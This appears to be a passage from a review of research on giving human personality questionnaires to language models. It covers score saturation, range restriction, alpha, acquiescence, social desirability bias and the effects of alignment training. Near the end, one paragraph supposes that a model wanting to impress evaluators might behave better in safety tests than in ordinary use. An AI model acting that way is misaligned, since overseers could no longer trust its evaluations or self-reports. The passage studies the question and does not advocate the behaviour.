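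To find out what the component reflects, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rate 300 of the items on six properties, such as how much an item concerns inner life and how good it makes the respondent look. For 289 of these items, the researchers could compare the ratings with the item's correlation with the component. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively, and socially desirable items negatively. With all six properties in the same regression, the standardized coefficients were .233 for inner life and −.406 for social desirability. Models at one end of the component are therefore readier to claim feelings and sensations, and less inclined to give answers that make them look good, than models at the other end.

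Those two tendencies are easy to confuse on a neuroticism scale. "Get stressed out easily" is unflattering, and it also implies that the respondent can feel stress. A model may disagree because the statement sounds bad or because it does not describe itself as having feelings, and its neuroticism score falls either way. "Sympathize with others' feelings" separates the two tendencies, because a model that only gives flattering answers should agree, while one that avoids claiming an inner life may not. So a single dimension that seems to run from good to bad may partly reflect how readily models describe themselves as having experiences.

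Plisiecki and colleagues also tested this by asking the models to answer as a typical human. If the models disagreed mainly about whether to claim experiences for themselves, that instruction should bring their answers closer together on items about experience. The items where answers converged most included some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, as expected, but also some about persistence and appearance. A score that gave these items more weight correlated at .864 with the component, but some of that agreement is built in because both were calculated from the same original answers. The six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component.

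### How 3% and 47.1% can both be true

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that models barely differ, with 3% of all the variance in scores lying between models. Plisiecki and colleagues find a dominant dimension on which models do differ, but the 47.1% it accounts for is a share of the between-model variance, not of all the variance.

Plisiecki and colleagues also standardized the scores by subtracting the average across models and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts every questionnaire on the same scale, but it removes the size of the differences between models. If the models' scores on a questionnaire have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, standardizing changes it to 1. If the differences had been ten times as large, the standardized scores would have been the same, and so would the 47.1%.

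If both figures applied to one set of data, the shared dimension would account for .471 × 3%, or about 1.4%, of the total variance. The studies used different models and questionnaires, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the findings don't contradict each other, because one dimension can account for nearly half of the differences between models even when those differences are tiny.

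Plisiecki and colleagues also removed any item on which all the models they retained for that questionnaire gave the same answer, since it has no variance to analyze. This removed only 32 items and left 1,354, so it probably hid little saturation. Of the 32, 30 came from a coping questionnaire that only two models had answered completely. An item could be nearly saturated and still be kept, because the models answered at temperature 1, which adds some randomness. If each of 50 models had a 97% chance of answering 5, all 50 would do so only about 22% of the time.

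### What a narrow range of scores costs

The main practical cost of saturation is that scores become poor at predicting anything. A correlation between a trait and a behavior depends partly on how much the respondents differ on the trait. If the relation between the two stays the same but the standard deviation of the trait scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of its former size, the correlation *r* becomes

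$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

Psychologists call this range restriction. Take a correlation of .20, around the upper end of what broad traits usually achieve in people, and suppose that the spread of scores falls to 30%. Then

$$r' = \frac{.30 \times .20}{\sqrt{1 - .04 + .0036}} = \frac{.060}{.982} \approx .06$$

The trait now accounts for less than 0.4% of the variance in the behavior, down from 4%. A respondent in the upper half on the trait has about a 52% chance of being in the upper half on the behavior, compared with 56% before.

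Any relation also becomes much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 194 respondents, but for a correlation of .06 they need around 2,100. Even Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models would be far too few to detect the smaller correlation, and models from the same family are not really independent respondents.

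The 30% is an illustrative assumption, but not an extreme one. Across repeated runs of GPT-4 Turbo, the standard deviation of honesty-humility scores was about 22% of the standard deviation among humans, although scores should vary more between different models than between runs of a single model.

The formula also assumes that the scores remain accurate and that the respondents have become more alike. A ceiling can produce the same narrow range of scores even when they have not. If two models differ in how considerate they are but both answer 5 to every item, the questionnaire misses a real difference that harder-to-endorse items might reveal. If the models are equally considerate, rewording the items will not help, because there is no difference between the models to predict from. The scores are the same in both cases, so only evidence from outside the questionnaire can tell them apart.

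### Why a high alpha does not rule saturation out

Cronbach's alpha depends on the differences between respondents, and in people a narrower range of scores usually lowers it. Suppose a ten-item scale has an alpha of .84. If the standard deviation of people's true scores shrank to 30% of its original value while the random error in their answers stayed the same, alpha would fall to about .32. A high alpha might therefore seem to offer some reassurance that scores have not saturated.

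With language models, the error can shrink too. A researcher can sample each answer many times and average the results, or set the temperature to 0. Suppose that after averaging, one model scores 4.80 on each of ten items, another 4.85 and a third 4.90. All ten items differ between the models by the same amounts, so alpha is 1, even though the scores span only a tenth of a point. Alpha depends on a ratio of variances, so multiplying or dividing every difference by ten doesn't change it.

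Alpha can also stay high when traits merge. Suppose a scale combines five agreeableness items and five conscientiousness items, and items of the same trait correlate at the IPIP average of .34. If the underlying traits correlated at only .20, the scale's alpha would be about .70, low enough to hint at a problem. If they correlated at .92, alpha would be about .83, almost the same as for a scale that measures one trait. Alpha therefore can't be used to distinguish a good agreeableness scale from a mix of pleasant statements if respondents don't distinguish between them.

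Items can also correlate because of the answer format. If each model gives the same number to every item, and that number differs between models, a scale without reverse-keyed items will have an alpha of 1. Across 29 personality and risk measures, Meyer and colleagues found that they could predict the apparent reliability of models' scores almost entirely from how the items were keyed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports alphas of .93 or higher on scales for behaviors specific to language models, but the scores barely correlate with people's ratings of the models' behavior.

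### Scales and models that do not saturate

Scales tend not to saturate when neither end is clearly better. Shao and colleagues gave their models a questionnaire about cognitive style, which scores preferences such as thinking and intuition, and found that the models varied more on it than on most of the Big Five. The models also differ on moral questions about values on which people disagree. Most of the nine models emphasized fairness and avoiding harm over authority, loyalty and purity, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and purity.

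Scores on dark traits saturate less reliably than one might expect. Bodroža and colleagues describe the earlier results as largely inconsistent. In *Is GPT-3 a Psychopath?* (2022), Xingxuan Li and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored higher than people on psychopathy, and that FLAN-T5-XXL, a Google model, scored higher on both psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In another study that Bodroža and colleagues review, four models had higher dark-trait scores than the human sample and two had lower ones. These were mostly early models. Shao and colleagues' 2026 results on dominance and sadistic impulses are more uniform, although Kimi-K2 scored well above the other models on dominance and opposition to equality.

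Models from the same company can also have different profiles. In Shao and colleagues' data, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite differed noticeably on conscientiousness and emotional stability, while the two Claude models had nearly identical profiles.

Plisiecki and colleagues found even larger gaps between models from the same company. On their main component, where the models' scores have a standard deviation of about 4.6, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored −7.54. In both pairs, the Pro version is much closer to the end of the scale where models give flattering answers and make few claims of inner experience. Two pairs are too few to establish that more capable models saturate more, but they show that a result for one version may not hold for another with nearly the same name.

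## Agreeing with everything and answering to look good

Acquiescence and socially desirable responding could each, in principle, produce saturated scores. They give different results on a scale with reverse-keyed items, so researchers can tell them apart.

On an agreeableness scale with five ordinary items and five reverse-keyed ones, a respondent who answers 5 to everything scores 3.0, because the reversed items cancel the ordinary ones. A respondent who always picks the flattering answer scores 5.0. Acquiescence alone therefore cannot saturate a balanced scale, but it can saturate a scale of ten ordinary items, where both respondents score 5.0. If a proportion *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the respondent who always answers 5 scores 5 − 4*p*, which is 4.2 when two items in ten are reversed.

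Few respondents are this extreme. Meyer and colleagues use a simple model that also covers milder cases. A respondent with trait level θ and response bias *b* gives, on average, an answer of θ + *b* to ordinary items and 6 − θ + *b* to reversed ones. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction. If *F* and *R* are the average answers to ordinary and reversed items before any flipping, then

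$$\theta = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3$$

| Respondent | *F* | *R* | Trait estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| Always flattering | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Fairly agreeable, leans toward yes | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Fairly agreeable, leans toward no | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

On a balanced scale, the last two respondents both score 4.0. With ordinary items only, they would score 4.5 and 3.5, a point apart even though they don't differ on the trait. The formula still can't distinguish flattery from real agreeableness, since both would produce the second row.

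### Agreement with opposite statements

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 for acquiescence. The researchers gave each model the 50-item IPIP questionnaire and compared the answers with those of just over a million people who had taken it online. They flipped the scores on the reversed items, then subtracted the average for those items from the average for the ordinary ones. This difference, which they call agree bias, equals 2*b* in the formula above. It is 0 for someone who answers both kinds of item consistently and 4 for someone who always answers 5.

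People's agree bias was close to 0 on average, while GPT-4's was 0.6 and those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were up to 1.5. Suppose a model has an extraversion score of 3.5. With an agree bias of 1.5, its answers would average 4.25 for statements like "Start conversations" and 3.25 for statements like "Keep in the background", so it would agree, at least slightly, with both. With GPT-4's agree bias, the averages would be 3.8 and 2.8, which is ordinary mild extraversion. GPT-4's agree bias was higher than that of 89% of people but, unlike those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, was not significantly different from the human distribution.

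Even the larger figure is too small to explain saturation. An agree bias of 1.5 adds 0.75 points to a scale of ordinary items and nothing to a balanced one.

The same researchers tested whether the models' answers group into the five traits found in people. They had each model answer the 60-item Big Five Inventory–2 as 100 personas, such as a vegan who practices yoga. In human data, a component analysis of this inventory gives five groups of items, one for each trait, with the reversed items pointing the opposite way from the ordinary ones. None of the three models produced this pattern under any prompt. GPT-4 partly separated ordinary from reversed items, and the others barely did.

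Acquiescence, the general tendency to agree, doesn't fully explain this failure either. People's answers to the inventory also fit the five-trait theory imperfectly, but the fit becomes acceptable, or nearly so, when the statistical model includes acquiescence. When the researchers tried the same correction on the language models' answers, the calculation did not converge on a solution.

The component analysis depends on the personas. Without a persona or a preset first answer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at temperature 1, so their answers varied too little to correlate. The result therefore shows that these models portrayed differences between people poorly, and is weaker evidence about the answers they give as themselves. The models are also old: *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* appeared in conference proceedings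 in November 2025 but used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, have since urged researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop AI-specific ones.

### Biases toward high and low answers

Newer evidence suggests that models have strong response biases, but these often push them away from agreeing. Meyer and colleagues compared their 56 models with nearly 21,000 people by correlating respondents' average answers to ordinary items with their average answers to reversed ones. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree more with "I worry about things" agree less with "I keep my cool". It is positive if they differ mainly in response bias, because those who give higher numbers to one kind of item also give higher numbers to the other.

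For the five traits, the correlations ranged from −.69 to −.82 in people and from +.61 to +.81 in the models. Under Meyer and colleagues' assumptions, bias accounts for a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the differences between respondents, where *r* is the correlation. For neuroticism, that share is 84% in the models (*r* = .68) and 9% in people (*r* = −.82).

Some models lean toward high numbers and others toward low ones, so this bias is not acquiescence. Each model leans fairly consistently across a questionnaire's items, so the bias isn't random noise either. It is also smaller in more capable models. In the spring of 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested ten commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. Across personality and risk measures, the commercial models' average bias was about half that of the openly available models, but still more than twice that of the average person.

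The 84% is a share of the differences between models, so it doesn't measure habits that all models have in common. If every model rated itself one point too calm, the correlation would not change. Meyer and colleagues argue that social desirability would appear as differences in the trait estimate, not in the bias. That is true if some models describe themselves more flatteringly than others, but if they all do so equally, only the average trait estimate changes.

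Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for yes-saying outside personality tests. He gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, questions about legal texts in several wordings. A neutral version might ask whether a contract clause is valid or void, while yes/no versions asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, the models accepted the first option less often when the question became a yes/no question, the opposite of what acquiescence should cause. Answers equivalent to the second option rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

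Braun concludes that the models are biased toward the word "no", whatever it means in context, but his counts don't quite support this. With the neutral wording, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394. It rejected the first option 2,145 times when that required a "no", and 1,918 times when that required a "yes" to "Do you disagree?" The other four models also rejected the first option more often under both of these wordings than under the neutral one. The models seem to have become more likely to reject whatever the question proposed, which is closer to the opposite of acquiescence. Legal classification is very different from self-description, and Braun used one prompt for each wording, so the result mainly shows that we shouldn't assume a language model leans toward yes.

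### One question at a time, or twenty

The best-known evidence for socially desirable responding comes from Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, varying the number of items per prompt from 1 to 20. Each prompt started a new conversation, so the model never saw earlier batches. If answers depended only on the trait and the item, batch size wouldn't matter.

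GPT-4's scores moved toward the desirable pole on all five traits. The last column gives the change in human standard deviations (SDs), the usual spread of scores among people:

| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
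| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.10 |

A person of average neuroticism whose score fell by 1.10 standard deviations would be calmer than about 86% of people. With one item per prompt, GPT-4 scored close to the midpoint on most traits, so a researcher using that method would have found an unremarkable profile. Even with twenty items, its scores were favorable but below the maximum, by 0.59 points for agreeableness.

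All eight models that Salecha and colleagues tested shifted in the same direction, but by very different amounts. When the number of items per prompt rose from one to ten, scores changed by an average of 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, compared with 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2. In both families, the newer model shifted more.

The researchers suspected that the models were recognizing the test, so they showed each model a few random items and asked where the items came from. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Better recognition did not always come with a larger shift in scores, since Claude 3 Haiku's scores shifted by only 0.29 standard deviations, less than GPT-3.5's.

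In a more informative second experiment, Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey and gave it a single question. Its scores moved toward the desirable end about as much as when it received five questions without being told what the test was. The effect therefore doesn't require a longer prompt.

The researchers also ruled out several simpler explanations:

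- **Memorized wording.** Paraphrased items produced a similar shift, so the models were not just matching sentences from their training data.
- **Question order.** Three ways of randomizing the items made little difference.
- **Random sampling.** The shift appeared at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.
- **Acquiescence.** With ordinary items only, GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points. With reversed items only, it fell to about 0.38 but did not disappear.

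Reversing the items roughly halved the shift, but yes-saying may not account for the other half. If the shift were the sum of desirability and yes-saying, the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should fall between the two one-sided versions. Its shift was 0.81 points, higher than either. The wording could also explain the smaller shift. Salecha and colleagues reversed items by adding negations, and a model that sometimes misses a "not" will give less extreme scores on those items even if it has no tendency to say yes. Whichever explanation is right, yes-saying cannot explain the shift that remains when the flattering answer is to disagree.

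### Newer models

GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 are now several generations old, and the pattern across model generations in 2024 is not a reliable guide to later ones. Recent work does show that flattering averages have persisted. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports scores from 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory on three OpenAI models, alongside human averages. Two of the models are shown here:

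| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 scores about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness and about 1.1 below it on neuroticism. On extraversion it scores slightly below the human average, whereas GPT-3.5 scored well above it. GPT-4's scores in the batch experiment also shifted least on extraversion. Extraversion may be less of a virtue than diligence or kindness, or it may fit a chatbot less well.

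These averages come from one way of asking, so they don't show whether GPT-5 would look more ordinary if each item were asked in a separate conversation. Meyer and colleagues asked every item that way, and their models clustered near the midpoint. That is consistent with the batch effect, but it is weak support because the two sets of models are so different.

### Recognizing the trait behind an item

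Recognizing the trait behind a single item may be easier than recognizing a personality test from five items. A statement about having "a forgiving nature" more or less names the trait it measures. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether models notice such cues and whether the cues affect their answers.

In the first experiment, they showed seven open models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measures it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 for a model that finds every correct pair and raises no false alarms. A model that found eight of ten agreeableness items but wrongly flagged two others would have an F1 of .80.

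For comparison, Song and colleagues used realistic exchanges, made up of requests that people had sent to chatbots or advice columns and several possible replies to each. One request is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. People had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and a reply counts as related to a trait if those ratings correlate at .30 or more with their scores on that trait.

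| Material | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 40-item values questionnaire (PVQ-40) | .69 |
| 21-item values questionnaire (PVQ-21) | .72 |
| 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) | .83 |
| 10-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-10) | .80 |
| Realistic exchanges | .09 |

Larger models were better than smaller ones at recognizing questionnaire items, but not at recognizing the exchanges. The cues are in the text itself, since a separate program that only compares the meanings of sentences matched 77% to 81% of questionnaire items to the right definition, but only 11% to 26% of the exchanges.

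The gap probably overstates how hard it is to detect a trait that is really present in the exchanges. A correlation of .30 is modest, so a reply labeled for agreeableness may have little to do with the trait, and a careful human reader might miss the connection too. But the high scores for the questionnaires don't depend on this comparison, and they indicate that models can usually tell what a questionnaire item measures.

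The second experiment tested whether this knowledge affects the answers. Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 to make the trait or value less obvious, while keeping the intended meaning and scoring direction. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

They measured structure with eta-squared, the share of the variation in a model's item scores that depends on which trait the items belong to. It is 1 if all the items within each trait get the same score and the traits differ. For the BFI-44, it would be about .09 if the items were assigned to traits at random.

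A respondent who always gave the flattering answer would have an eta-squared of 1, because after the reverse-keyed items are flipped, every neuroticism item would score 1 and every other item 5. A respondent who answered 5 to everything would have an eta-squared close to 0, because every trait would contain a mix of 5s and 1s after flipping. A high eta-squared can therefore come from flattering answers alone, without five separate traits.

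On the BFI-44, the average fell from .492 to .241, with declines in all eight models. After subtracting what chance would produce, the rewriting removed a little over 60% of the structure, even though the models could still recognize many of the traits (F1 fell only from .85 to .68). On the values questionnaire, structure fell from .526 to .432, with declines in five of the eight models, and the change was not statistically significant. The rewriting also hid the values less well, with F1 falling only from .70 to .63. Recognition and structure both fell less than on the BFI-44, as one would expect if recognition is partly responsible for the structure.

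Rewriting the items may have changed more than the cues. Saying that you keep a conversation going after everyone else has finished is a stronger claim than saying that you are talkative, and it sounds less appealing. If the new items are worse measures of the same traits, that would also weaken the structure in the answers. Human answers to both versions would help separate these explanations.

This result is compatible with Salecha and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing made no difference, because an ordinary paraphrase keeps the trait obvious. "I find it easy to forgive people" is as transparent as "has a forgiving nature". Together, the two results suggest that models respond to an item's evident meaning, not its exact wording, so replacing familiar sentences with new ones will help only if the new ones are less transparent.

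### The same effect in health questionnaires

In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) repeated the comparison between isolated and combined items with questionnaires about anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. He told GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o1-mini to answer as a random member of the public. Each model completed each questionnaire 100 times with every item in a separate request and 100 times with all the items together.

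With four models and four questionnaires, there were 16 comparisons. In 14 of them, the answers were significantly healthier when the model saw the whole questionnaire. Both exceptions concerned alcohol. GPT-4o barely changed, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the four models:

| Questionnaire | Items separately | Items together | Average in the population |
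|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | 13.0 to 15.8 | 7.6 to 10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (0 to 27) | 13.5 to 17.5 | 5.6 to 11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol use (higher is worse) | 2.5 to 13.1 | 2.7 to 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Lifestyle (out of 100, higher is healthier) | 59.6 to 64.4 | 70.8 to 75.2 | 73.9 |

O'Malley interprets the shift as social desirability, but perhaps a model that recognizes the questionnaire can better predict how people tend to answer it. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the score moved closer to the population average. Even with the whole questionnaire in view, the simulated members of the public scored far higher for anxiety and depression than real people usually do. GPT-4o mini's alcohol score moved only very slightly closer, but it rose from below the average to above it, which would fit this explanation and which social desirability cannot explain.

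This is only a possibility. O'Malley uses the averages only as a rough guide, because they come from particular populations and the prompt gave no age, sex or country. The explanation works less well for personality scores. With twenty items per prompt, GPT-4 went past the human averages in the earlier table on all five traits, by about 0.1 points on openness and a full point on neuroticism. Those averages come from a different questionnaire, so the comparison is rough, but on four of the traits the gap looks too large to come from better knowledge of the typical person.

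O'Malley lists other possible explanations. A complete questionnaire makes the prompt longer, it may push the model toward a more clinical style, and its mixture of items may balance the prompt's tone. The single-question experiment by Salecha and colleagues suggests that prompt length isn't the whole explanation, but they used a personality test. O'Malley calls the study formative because its four models all date from 2024 and come from one company.

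### Whether "desirability" implies a wish to impress

The phrase "socially desirable responding" suggests that the respondent is trying to look good. Psychologists can sometimes test for this motive in people by changing the audience, as Paulhus did when he compared anonymous answers with public ones. A language model that intended to impress would have to represent a reader whose approval it sought, and its answers would have to depend on what that reader would think of them. The experiments above don't test for this. Telling GPT-4 that it is taking a Big Five survey gives it information about the task, but not about who will see the answers.

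A learned association would produce the same results without any such goal. Training text contains many self-descriptions in which people say they are considerate and deny insulting anyone. A model that has learned to predict such text will give a high probability to "agree" after a statement people approve of. Twenty sentences like "Start conversations" with a rating scale almost certainly come from a questionnaire, though one on its own could come from many kinds of text.

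Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model's answers average 4.4 when the text looks like a personality questionnaire and 3.2 when it looks like something else. If one item makes a questionnaire 30% likely, the expected score is

$$.30 \times 4.4 + .70 \times 3.2 = 3.56$$

If twenty items make it 90% likely, the expected score is .90 × 4.4 + .10 × 3.2 = 4.28. The score rises by 0.72 points, roughly the size of the shift that Salecha and colleagues found, although the model is only inferring what kind of text it is continuing. The same inference explains why a label works as well as extra items and why paraphrasing makes no difference.

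Some independent evidence suggests that models have learned how people flatter themselves. In *The Structure, Inflation, and Malleability In Large Language Models' Representations*, Hu, Garcia-Arch and Korn (2026) had models estimate how people judge their own personalities and those of others. The models reproduced the human tendency to see oneself more favorably, but overestimated its size. A model that has learned this exaggerated pattern could give overly favorable answers just by answering as it expects a person to.

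The researchers who ran the batch experiment also do not claim that the models intend to look good. In the Stanford HAI interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt attributes the effect to behavior in the training data that later training reinforced, and notes that nobody taught the models how to answer a personality survey. Aadesh Salecha calls it human behavior that the models learned implicitly. The title's claim that the models want to be liked goes much further than either researcher does. In PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, the two described the models as trying to appear likable, with the word "try" in quotation marks.

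Instructing a model to make a good impression doesn't show whether it tries to do so without being told. Okada and colleagues found large shifts in rating-scale answers under such instructions. In *GenPT* (2026), about 60% of the Big Five answers that changed under desirability framings moved in the intended direction, where 50% would indicate no systematic effect. A model that can shift its answers this way can identify which ones look good, but it may only be following the instruction.

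A better test would keep the items and the label the same but change what the prompt says about the reader. It could say that nobody would see the answers, or that the reader admired bluntness. A model trying to impress should then show a weaker or different profile, while a model with a fixed association between approved statements and agreement should barely change its answers. A change would still need careful interpretation, because people adjust their writing to their audience and a model could have learned that pattern.

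A flattering answer may also be accurate. A chatbot that is polite in nearly every conversation can reasonably deny that it insults people, and by Leising and colleagues' definition that would not count as socially desirable responding. The batch effect weakens this explanation. GPT-4's agreeableness score was 3.64 with one item per prompt and 4.41 with twenty, and these scores cannot both describe the same model accurately. Only its behavior in conversations could show which is more accurate.

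Whether a model is trying to look good or has only learned to associate statements with answers matters most for predicting how it will behave outside the questionnaire. A model that wanted to impress its evaluators might also behave better in a safety test than in ordinary use, and its answers to any direct question about itself would be suspect. If the model has only learned which answers usually follow which statements, the problem may be limited to questions with an obvious approved answer, and better questions could reduce it.

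## What alignment training does to the answers

A model could learn to agree with approved statements from the ordinary text of its pretraining, or from the later training that turns it into an assistant. Several research groups suspect the later training, on the strength of an argument with four steps:

1. Alignment training rewards replies that are warm, careful and helpful.
2. The effect spreads from how the model treats users to how it describes itself.
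3. Questionnaire items name the rewarded qualities, or their opposites.
4. The model's answers therefore move toward the desirable pole.

Few would dispute that training rewards such replies, since developers intend it to. In 2023, *RealBehavior* described helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the consensus goals. There is also little doubt that the items name these qualities, because models can usually tell which trait an item measures. Researchers have directly tested whether scores change by comparing models before and after training. The argument also requires that training a model's conduct changes how it describes itself, and this step has the least direct evidence. Raters mostly compare replies to requests, and they presumably seldom see a model rate itself on items such as "Insult people".

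### How a reward could change a rating

Many kinds of preference training reward a model for preferred text and penalize it for moving far from the model it started as. If training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer *y* is

$$P(y) = \frac{P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/c}}{\sum_{y'} P_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/c}}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before preference training, *r* is the reward and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. The training reweights answers that the model could already give.

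Suppose a model rates "Sympathize with others' feelings" from 1 to 5 with probabilities .10, .20, .40, .20 and .10, and the reward doubles the weight of an answer for each extra point of agreement. The expected score rises from 3.00 to 3.79. If the model starts instead with probabilities .01, .02, .07, .30 and .60, the same reward raises the expected score only from 4.46 to 4.75. A small change after training can therefore mean that the reward was weak or that the base model already leaned toward the flattering answer.

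The formula covers only text that the training rewards. If the training data contains no questionnaires, a rating will change only if the model generalizes from other kinds of reply.

### An early comparison

*RealBehavior* gave two IPIP questionnaires to three successive OpenAI models. Developers had tuned the first two, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, largely on examples of good answers. They then made text-davinci-003 by adding reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human preferences between replies supply the reward. The last two models are therefore the closest of the three to a before-and-after test of preference training:

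| Trait | 100 items: before | 100 items: after | 120 items: before | 120 items: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.62 | 4.49 | 3.37 | 3.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.42 | 4.73 | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Extraversion | 3.22 | 3.42 | 3.55 | 3.57 |
| Agreeableness | 3.51 | 4.39 | 2.89 | 4.20 |
| Emotional stability | 2.55 | 3.77 | 2.11 | 2.61 |

*RealBehavior* attributes the pattern to RLHF, on the grounds that harmlessness is closely related to agreeableness and conscientiousness but not to extraversion or emotional stability. The small changes in extraversion fit this explanation well. Emotional stability doesn't, because it rose by 1.22 points on the 100-item questionnaire, more than agreeableness did (0.88). On the 120-item questionnaire, text-davinci-003 still scored below the midpoint for emotional stability, so even the RLHF model did not have a uniformly flattering profile at that stage.

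The comparison covers only one pair of models, and neither is a base model. It is mainly of historical interest because it shows that researchers had observed the effect and suspected its cause by 2023.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Song and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models, with each pair sharing the same pretraining. Because base models can't reliably write out a rating on request, the researchers used each version's probabilities for the numbered options, averaged over two orders of the options. They gave both versions the same plain text without chat formatting, so any difference must come from the instruction tuning and not from addressing the model as an assistant.

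The table shows how scores for three prosocial qualities changed from the base version to the tuned one. The qualities are benevolence (care for people close to oneself), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature) and agreeableness. Benevolence and universalism are scored from 1 to 6, and agreeableness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Benevolence | Universalism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.003 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
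| Gemma3-4B | +2.22 | +2.14 | +0.76 |
| Gemma3-27B | +1.06 | +0.83 | +0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +1.05 | +1.06 | +0.34 |

Scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average across all 12. One of the 11 increases is only 0.003 points, which is effectively no change. Gemma3-4B accounts for nearly half of the total increase, and without it the average is 0.60. Overall, scores rose clearly in three models and hardly at all in the fourth.

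Zierahn and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions and found signs of a systematic shift toward socially desirable traits on the Big Five. The shift seems to have been modest, since they found that differences between models make up only 3% of the variance. If that figure covers equal numbers of base and tuned models and applies to each trait separately, the average gap between base and tuned models is at most $2\sqrt{.03}$, or about 0.35 standard deviations of all the scores. If nine models in ten were tuned, the gap could reach about 0.58. With a standard deviation of 1 point, both figures are smaller than the average that Song and colleagues report, though the models and questionnaires differ.

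Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested six base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and their tuned versions. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation 27 times, three times for each combination of three prompts and three temperatures. High openness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism predicted that a model was tuned. Extraversion and conscientiousness were not significant predictors. The coefficient for conscientiousness was −0.61 (*p* = .089), whereas the argument from alignment training predicts a positive one, since carefulness is among the rewarded qualities.

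Han and colleagues used logistic regression, so these coefficients describe odds. The coefficient of 1.48 for openness means that an increase of one standard deviation in openness multiplies the odds that a model is tuned by $e^{1.48}$, or about 4.4, if its other traits stay the same. Han and colleagues interpret the coefficients as differences in scores, and take 1.48 to mean that tuned models score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness. Because the coefficients don't measure those differences, the results show the direction of the changes better than their size. They also leave open whether tuned models had higher average conscientiousness, because traits that rise together can explain the same difference, and the regression may attribute little of it to conscientiousness.

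Tuned models' scores varied less on every trait except agreeableness, where the difference was not significant. The paper's introduction gives the decrease as 40% for the Big Five, while a chart caption gives it as 60% to 66%. Either would be a large reduction and could make scores look saturated even if their averages barely moved.

The traits also became more closely connected. In the tuned models, self-regulation was higher when openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness were higher and neuroticism was lower. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were significantly associated with it. Han and colleagues see this as a more coherent profile that mostly resembles the human pattern. The same result would also appear if training merged the traits into a single favorable dimension, as they appear to have merged in Zierahn and colleagues' data.

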